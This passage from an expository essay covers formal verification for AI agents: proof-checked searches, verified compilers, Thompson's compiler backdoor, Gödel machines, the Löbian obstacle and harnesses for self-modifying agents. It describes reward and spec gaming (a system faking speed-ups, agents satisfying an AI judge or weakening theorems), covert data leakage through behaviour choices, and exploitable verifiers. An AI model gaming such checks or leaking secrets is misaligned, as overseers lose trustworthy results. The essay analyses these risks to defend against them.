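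A search can reduce this work by looking for the program and its proof together. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026), a candidate consists of numbers that fill in a fixed form of controller and a fixed form of certificate, and the search keeps it only if the certificate passes its checks. Certificates for controllers are typically functions like V in the pharmacy example, so with the form fixed, finding one means finding a few good numbers. A search for new agent designs would need to vary the structure of the controller, which the experiments didn't do.

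### Faster programs with proofs of equivalence

Ye and colleagues tested something close to Chlipala's proposal for language models. An agent receives a function f written in Lean and has to produce a faster function f′ with a proof that

for every input x: f(x) = f′(x).

The old program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one. The agent can change the algorithm completely. In one example, the original function finds the length of the longest increasing sequence that can be picked out of a list. It tries both taking and skipping each number, which leads to about a billion combinations for 30 numbers in increasing order. The agent's version stores intermediate results in a table and needs fewer than 500 comparisons for the same list. It ran more than 4,000 times as fast in the researchers' benchmark.

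Agents found faster versions, with proofs, for 156 of 189 small functions. The median speed-up was 1.12×, but the geometric mean was 1.85× because a few functions sped up far more than the rest.

The researchers then had agents translate 17 applications from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean, and tested the translations against the originals. Agents produced 92 proved rewrites of functions in these applications, with a geometric mean speed-up of 1.86. The applications ran faster in 47 of 51 scenarios, but the average speed-up was only 1.12. A faster function reduces only the time an application spends running that function. If a function accounts for 20% of the running time and becomes twice as fast, the whole application speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 1.11.

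These gains are relative to the Lean translations. Only 15 of the 92 rewritten functions were faster than their counterparts in the original languages, so the study doesn't yet show that the method speeds up software people use. It does show that agents can find and prove substantial improvements, at least for functions whose effects can be described in Lean.

With a proof for every input, developers can safely show the agent the inputs on which they will measure its speed. If tests decided what counted as correct, the agent could simply store the expected answers. Here it can only choose which inputs to make fast. It may even write a special version g for inputs with some property P, such as lists that are already sorted, and use the original function for the rest:

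h(x) = g(x) if P(x) holds, and h(x) = f(x) otherwise.

Proving that g agrees with f wherever P holds is then enough to prove h correct everywhere.

Ye and colleagues contrast their method with systems in which agents prove that a rewrite meets a written specification. One of these is lean-zip, the verified compression library from the earlier fuzzing experiment. The difference affects which programs a search could select. A compressor that returns its input unchanged satisfies lean-zip's round-trip theorem and would be faster than almost any other, so a search that ranked programs by speed would favour it. Requiring the same output as the old compressor rules out this program, but it also rules out an improved version that makes files smaller. An engineer who wanted smaller files would need a specification that requires correct decompression and a score that rewards both speed and smaller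 files.

### Evolving workflows and agents

An agent's success at open-ended work is harder to score than the speed of a function. Lean4Agent checks whether the steps of an agent's workflow fit together. Its evolutionary component, LeanEvolve, starts with a workflow that passed this check but failed on a particular problem. Lean4Agent also checks the finished run, relying partly on an AI judge, to identify the failed step and the condition it violated. A language model then rewrites that step, and the agent tries the same problem again. In one case, the workflow had treated a software repair as verified although tests were still failing. The revised workflow included instructions to trace the whole chain of errors and run the relevant tests, and the agent's next repair passed.

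Wang and colleagues compared this with revisions by a language model that didn't get the formal diagnosis. They used 20 questions about AI papers, all of which the agents had initially answered wrongly. Averaged over five models, guided revisions solved about 22% and unguided ones about 15%, a difference of between one and two questions per attempt. The AI judge also contributed to the diagnosis, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of formal checking. On 50 difficult software repairs, LeanEvolve raised the success rate from 56.9% to 64.4%, but it also received the results of the failed tests before retrying the same problems.

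The experiment still suggests that formal methods can help a search more by reporting which condition failed, and where, than by returning only a pass or fail. Such a report gives the language model something specific to fix.

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) searches for complete agents that obey a formal rule on every valid input. A planning model writes each agent as a Dafny program. Whenever the agent calls an AI model, a wrapper checks the answer against a formal condition. If the answer fails, the wrapper calls the model again, up to a fixed number of times. If every answer fails, it uses a simple backup program that provably meets the condition. Like a proof about a harness, the proof about the agent remains valid after the search trains the AI model further. Among the agents that pass proof checking, the search chooses the one with the best score on sample tasks.

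*VeriSEA*, an earlier draft of the same work, explains the method with a small scientific problem, recovering a formula from noisy measurements. The correct formula is f(x) = √(1.23x) for x ≥ 0, but the search is given only the measurements and two bounds: f(x) is at least x⁰·⁸ for x up to 1, and at least √x for larger x.

One candidate has the form ax + b, with a and b between 0 and 1. The verifier rejects it because some permitted values, such as a = b = 0, break the bounds. Another candidate has the form axᵈ, with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. It satisfies the bounds for all permitted values of a and d, so a single proof covers them all. Ordinary numerical optimisation then finds a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, close to the correct values of 1.109 and 0.5.

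This is a practical way to limit the work of proving. After proving one design, the search can try thousands of settings without proving anything else. It also removes bad designs before spending time tuning them.

The draft compares the full method with the same search without the rule enforced, on four tasks. In the first two, the agent adds notes to a Dafny program so that the program verifies, and the rule is that the agent may not change the program itself. In the other two, the agent serves customers using an AI model of only about 8 billion parameters, and the rule is the company's policy on matters such as refunds.

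| Task | Success without the rule | Violations without the rule | Success with the rule | Violations with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 84.8% | 5.1% | 97.0% | 0 |
| DafnyBench | 79.2% | 7.9% | 89.1% | 0 |
| Retail customer service | 49.4% | 10.3% | 53.6% | 0 |
| Airline customer service | 44.7% | 25.5% | 52.6% | 0 |

The zeros follow from the proofs. The improvement in success is more surprising, because restrictions often make a task harder. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the rule steers the search toward better agents by removing bad candidates. That may be right, but in the customer-service tests the version without the rule also didn't receive the policy, so part of the improvement may come from having the policy. In the airline test, the difference is roughly three conversations out of about 40.

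Banerjee and colleagues also found that many programs that satisfied the specification scored very low on the task. In the Dafny tasks, for instance, an agent that always returned the program unchanged would never break the rule but would accomplish nothing. The search still needs scores from sample tasks to decide which of the safe agents are useful, and those scores have all the limits of testing.

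### Proof checkers as training rewards

Training a neural network is also a search, over settings of its parameters. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A proof checker can supply the reward. This works well for models that write proofs, because the statement to prove is fixed, the kernel checks proofs reliably, and nobody needs to grade them. Ye and colleagues note that provers trained with reinforcement learning have reached the level of mathematical olympiads.

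A yes-or-no reward has the same drawback in training as in evolution. A common method compares several attempts at the same problem and learns from the differences between their rewards. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and makes eight attempts per problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.8%.

In the other 99.2% of cases, all eight attempts get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. Training therefore needs easier problems at first, or partial credit.

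*VeriSEA* measures how much a formal check contributes as a reward, which is rarely measured. A small language model had to turn word problems into mathematical expressions. The formal check covered only whether an expression was well formed, and a separate score measured whether it was correct.

| Training reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No training | 53.2% |
| Formal condition only | 55.3% |
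| Correct answers only | 61.7% |
| Both | 66.0% |

The 2.1 points from the formal condition alone amount to one problem in a test set of about 50. The model could hardly learn more from a weak specification, because a well-formed expression can still be wrong. A stronger specification would require a formal account of what each word problem means.

Training a general agent raises the same difficulty. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) builds on Lean4Agent to give rewards at several levels of an agent's work, which provides partial credit for long tasks. Lean or an ordinary program checks the properties that a program can decide, and an AI judge examines the evidence for those that require interpretation. The judge's rewards are less reliable than a proof, and an agent could learn to satisfy the judge without doing the work.

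### A database that forgets

A search keeps whatever raises the score, so it exploits gaps in a specification just as it exploits gaps in tests. When the score rewards speed, the easiest way to raise it is often to make the agent do less.

Ye and colleagues describe how Jitskit, an AI system that builds software for a particular workload, appeared to achieve a sixfold speed-up in tests. The program had stopped storing the test values and was regenerating them on request. A theorem about every possible value would have ruled this out, because a program can't regenerate data it couldn't predict.

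A theorem can leave a similar gap. Suppose an agent has to speed up a database, and the specification requires every read to return the value most recently written. The original database confirms a change only after saving it to disk, so that a power failure can't erase it. If saving to disk takes a millisecond and writing to memory takes a microsecond, a version that keeps everything in memory can confirm changes about 1,000 times as fast and get excellent benchmark results. This version loses every record when the power fails, but the proof that it meets the specification is still valid, because the specification's model doesn't include power failures.

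A single programmer would be unlikely to make this mistake, but a search tries many programs and keeps the fastest. If one candidate in 10,000 dropped durable storage, a search of 100,000 independent candidates would include at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%.

That candidate would probably win, so selection can turn a rare mistake into the expected result. A proof doesn't reduce this risk unless the specification forbids the mistake.

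Using the old database as the specification might not help either. Ye and colleagues' equality theorem covers a function's return values and any effects described inside Lean. Their study excludes reading and writing files because Lean doesn't define what those operations do. Two versions could return identical answers even if only one saved anything.

To close the gap, engineers have to include power failures in the model. A power failure can happen at any step, and it erases memory but leaves the disk unchanged. The specification then requires every confirmed change to be readable after a restart. To prove this, the engineers can use the invariant that the disk contains every confirmed change, possibly as a log entry. The version that works only in memory breaks this invariant when it confirms its first change, so it can't be proved to meet the new specification.

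The next search may find a different omission, such as the fact that a disk can report data as saved while the data is still in the disk's temporary memory. Engineers can look for such cases by testing the winning program on real hardware, under conditions that the search did not include. For the database, cutting the power during a few hundred writes would reveal the problem within an afternoon.

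## Do the guarantees last when an agent rewrites itself?

When an agent rewrites its own program, a fault in an early version can spread to all later ones. People can prove properties of the version they wrote, but they may never read the versions that follow. Whether the original proof still helps depends on which parts the agent can change.

### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler written in the language it translates can compile its own source code to produce a new compiler. In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, Chlipala proposes this as a test problem for AI safety. Programmers have used compilers to improve the compilers themselves for decades, and correctness has a clear definition, which is that every program a compiler outputs must behave as its source program does.

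Let B₀ be the machine code of the first compiler, and let K₁, K₂, … be the source code of later versions. Bₙ₊₁ is what Bₙ outputs when it compiles Kₙ₊₁. Suppose someone has proved that B₀ is correct, and that each new source comes with a proof that it describes a correct compiler. The induction then has two parts:

- B₀ is correct.
- If Bₙ is correct, then Bₙ₊₁ behaves as Kₙ₊₁ does. The proof for Kₙ₊₁ shows that a program with this behaviour is a correct compiler, so Bₙ₊₁ is correct.

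Every version is therefore correct, however many there are. If all versions share one source K, a single proof is enough. But a compiler whose output depends only on its input soon stops improving. B₁ and B₂ both behave as K does, so they produce the same machine code when they compile K, which makes B₃ identical to B₂. Further improvement has to come from new source code, or from a search with a time limit, in which a faster compiler can try more candidates. Chlipala's test problem includes a large search that runs on many processors at once.

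CakeML, which compiles a version of the programming language ML, is the best-known compiler that has a proof of this kind and compiles itself. Its developers proved it correct in the proof assistant HOL4. According to *Metamath Zero* (2019), in 2014 they completed the bootstrap, the step in which the compiler compiles itself. CompCert can't compile itself because it compiles C but isn't written in C. *We bootstrapped a verified compiler for an imperative language in Rocq* (2025) presents the first standalone bootstrap of a verified compiler in Rocq.

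The induction preserves only the properties that "behaves as" covers. If "behaves as" means that two programs give the same outputs for the same inputs, a later version could still leak secrets through a side channel such as timing.

### Thompson's hidden backdoor

The first part of the induction, that B₀ is correct, is easy to overlook. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how an attacker could exploit it:

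1. The attacker changes the source code of a C compiler so that it recognises the Unix login program. The compiled login program then accepts a secret password as well as the user's own.
2. The attacker adds code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this source and installs the machine code as the official compiler.
4. The attacker removes both changes from the source.

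From then on, every compiler built from the clean source contains the backdoor, and so does every login program it compiles. The backdoor does not appear in the source code of either program.

A proof about the compiler's source wouldn't expose the attack either, because the source is correct. The fault is in B₀, which outputs a login program that accepts a password the original would reject. To rule out the backdoor, someone has to prove a theorem about B₀'s machine code. CakeML's developers proved such a theorem for their own compiler by using HOL4 itself to translate it into machine code, as *Computational Logic* (2017) explains. The theorem applies to that machine code, and no ordinary compiler is involved in the translation.

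However, HOL4 is also a compiled program. Thompson notes that the same trick works in any program that handles other programs, and even in a processor's microcode, the low-level code that carries out its instructions. A proof assistant can't settle the matter by verifying itself. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) points out that someone may be able to use a bug in a prover to prove that the prover has no bugs. It proposes making the part that people must inspect as small as possible, leaving only the machine code of a small verifier and the statement of the theorem that it is correct. Rechecking the proof with unrelated checkers on different machines also helps.

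### The Gödel machine

A compiler's specification stays the same however often someone recompiles it. An agent that can also rewrite the part that decides which changes to accept is harder to reason about. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the classic design for such an agent. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates how it works. The machine starts with a problem solver, which does the useful work, and a proof searcher, which looks for a new program together with a proof that

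the utility of switching to the new program now > the utility of continuing the search.

A Gödel machine hands control to a new program once it has checked a proof that the switch would yield higher utility, a score that the designers define in advance. The new program may rewrite almost everything, including the problem solver and the proof searcher, but not the hardware's clock or its inputs from outside.

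Schmidhuber shows that each switch is globally optimal. The value of not switching includes every alternative that the search might find later, so the machine doesn't switch for a small gain if waiting for a better program would score higher. This guarantee depends on the axioms about the hardware and environment being true and on the score measuring what people want.

In practice, such proofs are very hard to find. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, explain that people usually judge learning systems by noisy measurements. If an agent revises its instructions for choosing hotels, travellers may give better reviews, but no known axioms imply that they will. A Gödel machine that finds no proof keeps its original program.

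*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves, with a formalisation in Lean, that no program that always finishes can accept every real improvement to an agent and reject every other change. To see why, suppose a proposed version first runs a calculation and, if that finishes, does every task better than before. It is an improvement only if the calculation finishes, and no program can decide this for every calculation. This limit disappears if evaluations have a fixed length and the list of proposals is finite, because a computer can then try them all.

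Researchers have therefore replaced proofs with estimates. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues approximated Schmidhuber's design with coding agents that edit their own code. They found that an agent's benchmark score does not reliably predict its potential for further self-improvement.

Wu and colleagues instead require statistical evidence for each change and limit the total risk over the whole run. A fixed standard for each change isn't enough. If a test wrongly accepts 5% of useless changes, and an agent proposes 100 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is

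1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

One remedy is to allow an error rate of 2.5% for the first proposal and halve it for each later one, so the total never exceeds 5%. The standard then becomes stricter with every proposal, and the agent misses more real improvements.

### An agent that approves its successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem that remains even if finding proofs costs nothing. It is now called the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. Suppose an agent A acts only when it has proved in a logic T that the action is safe. A considers building a faster successor, B, that uses the same logic and follows the same rule. B will meet situations that A can't foresee, so A can't check B's actions one by one. It needs a general argument. Write □p for "T proves p":

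1. From B's program, A can prove that if B takes an action b, then □safe(b).
2. To approve B, A has to prove that if B takes an action b, then safe(b).
3. To get from the first statement to the second, A needs □safe(b) → safe(b).

Step 3 means that whatever T proves about safety is true. By Löb's theorem, if T proves □p → p, then T also proves p, so T can prove step 3 only for actions it can already prove safe directly. If T proved □p → p for every statement p, it would prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent.

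The proof of Löb's theorem relies on a sentence L that refers to itself. L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then p", or □L → p. Gödel showed how to construct such sentences in any logic with enough arithmetic. Now assume that T proves □p → p. The following argument can be carried out inside T:

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves □L → p, because the two are equivalent.
2. T can confirm its own proof of L, so it also proves □L.
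3. Combining these gives a proof of p. So □L → □p.
4. By assumption, □p → p. So □L → p.
5. This is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L, and therefore □L holds.
6. From □L and step 4, p follows.

Löb's theorem implies that A can't approve B on the ground that B's proofs are sound, but it doesn't imply that B is dangerous. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) states that a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". Limiting the length of proofs doesn't automatically solve the problem, since *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) establishes a version of the theorem for proofs of bounded length.

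### Ways round the obstacle

One way for an agent to approve a successor is to give it a weaker logic, because a strong logic can prove that a weaker one is sound. Researchers do such soundness proofs with real proof assistants. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) describes a proof that HOL is sound, done in HOL with an extra axiom asserting that a very large type exists. But if every agent approves only successors with weaker logics, the logic gets weaker with each generation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents that avoid this decline in theory.

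A successor can also keep the same logic if it has to meet a lower standard. Milawa, a proof assistant that Jared Davis developed, can replace its own proof checker while it runs. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, explain the condition. Before the switch, the user must prove, and the current checker must accept, that

for every x: if the new checker accepts x as a proof, then the original checker accepts some proof p of the same statement.

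This condition doesn't concern whether the statement is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't block it. Milawa goes through ten such extensions, called levels 2 to 11. The original checker needs every step written out, while the last can accept a series of automatic proof commands as a single step. The proofs get much shorter, but the final checker can't prove anything that the original couldn't. If the original had accepted a false statement, its successors might accept it too. Davis and Myreen ruled that out by proving, in HOL4 rather than Milawa, that the 1,700-line kernel and the machine code that runs it are sound.

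*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests using the successor only as a theorem-proving assistant to the original agent, which makes the decisions. For an agent that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The drawback is that the original agent has to remain in place and approve every action.

Another option is to change the logic so that the proof of Löb's theorem no longer works. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents whose knowledge is always true but who don't always know whether they know something. For such agents, step 2 of the proof can fail. People may be like this, but the approach is less useful for an agent whose knowledge consists of machine-checked proofs, because a computer can always confirm that a valid proof is valid.

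Agents can also reason with probabilities instead of proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to such agents. It also sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would preserve their own properties in later versions. These are early results about idealised agents, and an agent that uses probabilities to approve its successor gives outsiders no proof to recheck.

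### A checker that the agent can't replace

The obstacle arises because the agent has to justify its own logic. Engineers can avoid this by choosing one logic T, one checker and one specification at the start, and keeping all three outside the agent. Whenever the agent proposes a new version Aₙ₊₁, it must supply a proof in T of

Spec(Aₙ₊₁).

The checker accepts or rejects the proof, as it would for a packet filter. People decide to rely on T before the first version runs, and they themselves infer that if T is sound and the checker works, every installed version meets the specification. So nobody needs a proof in T that everything T proves is true.

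This works only if the agent cannot install a new version without going through the checker. The specification must also be about what the new version does, such as staying within a spending limit. If it required each version to approve only safe successors based on their own proofs, the obstacle would return.

The drawback is that the agent may not revise the specification or the checker, even to improve them. If it noticed that negative payments could get round its spending limit, it could report the gap but couldn't add the missing condition to the specification. Similarly, if its checker had been the version of Lean's kernel whose bug allowed the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, every later version of the agent would have faced the same faulty check until people replaced the kernel. People must also decide on any new specification, and the old proofs don't show that existing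 components meet it.

### A menu of safe behaviours

A fixed specification still has to leave room for designs that nobody has thought of yet, but not as much as the one that let an e-mail server hide a card number in the order of its messages. That server could choose a different ordering rule in every state. With Chlipala's menu F of safe deterministic behaviours, the specification instead becomes

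there is one f in F such that, for every state s: answer(s) = f(s).

For the e-mail server, the menu could contain sorting by date, by sender and by size. In Chlipala's words, the system "gets to surprise us exactly once", which here would be when the server chooses one of these. After that, the employee's own messages would determine their order.

Each time an agent rewrites itself, it could choose a new behaviour. Choosing one of 1,024 behaviours can convey 10 bits of information, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A 16-digit card number needs 54 bits, so an agent that chose again every night could leak a whole card number in six nights using only those 1,024 behaviours. To prevent this, the agent has to choose only once or base its choices only on information that isn't secret.

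Chlipala suggests the idea could apply far beyond compilers. In one example, the behaviours on the menu design future factories in very different ways, but all of them respect human rights. He calls this the closest thing he has to a reusable principle for AI alignment. Researchers have shown that it works in particular cases for software. Before it could be applied to factories, someone would have to define respect for human rights in logic, and the menu doesn't make that easier.

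### Systems that check an agent's changes to itself

L3M, Amazon's harness written in Lean, lets an agent extend itself without gaining new permissions. Suppose an agent often searches a project for comments that mark unfinished work. It can write the search as a short Lean program, which the harness then offers it as a tool. Before loading the program, the harness checks that:

- the file is a single expression that uses only approved building blocks, with no placeholders or new axioms;
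- the program's type lists every kind of access it uses, so a program that fetches web pages without declaring this is rejected;
- the agent already has permission for everything on the list.

Eisenach and colleagues proved that an accepted program directly names only approved operations. Their larger claim, that the checks together confine even a malicious program, is supported by an informal argument and tests. The benefit of these programs is also uncertain so far. On 37 programming tasks, agents restricted to tools that the harness could undo or limit in advance solved 10 (27.0%) with such programs and 9 (24.3%) without them, though the researchers had not tuned the system to encourage agents to use the programs.

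L3M could also help an agent improve L3M's own source code. Lean would refuse to build a version that broke one of the theorems, but Eisenach and colleagues point out that a change to the theorem itself would still build. An agent could weaken the theorem's statement or add an assumption. They therefore recommend that someone other than the agent hold the specification and the evaluation criteria, and that every candidate also be judged on the assumptions its proofs use.

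Other recent systems use proofs for more limited purposes, or not at all. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that rewrite how they search for proofs. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits its own harness. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a system in which every change must pass a statistical test that remains valid no matter how often someone checks the results.

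| System | What the agent can change | What stays fixed | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| L3M | Its tools, and rules for reacting to events | Its permissions, which only a parent agent or a person can change | Added programs directly name only approved operations |
| *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents* | Its workflow, tools and proof-writing code | The software that rechecks each proof in Lean | The mathematical theorems it solves, but nothing about its conduct |
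| *Infinity Machine* | Most of its harness | The core software and the hidden tests | Nothing; sandboxes and file checks enforce the rules |
| *Self-Evolving Agents* | Prompts, tools, learned reward models and skills | The underlying AI model | No individual change; the guarantees are statistical |

A change can pass a proof checker without being useful. *Loom in Lean* (2026), a post by the blogger lispmeister, proposed using Lean's type checker to check an agent's changes to its own memory software, but warned that a search function that always returned nothing would pass every check. A day later, lispmeister dropped the plan for the memory software after installing an existing memory tool that solved the problem without a theorem prover.

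A test can be wrong even if the agent can't change it. The Infinity Machine rejects any edit that alters a single byte of its core files and holds unusually large improvements for review, but two of its operator's verifiers were exploitable for a full iteration before they were fixed.
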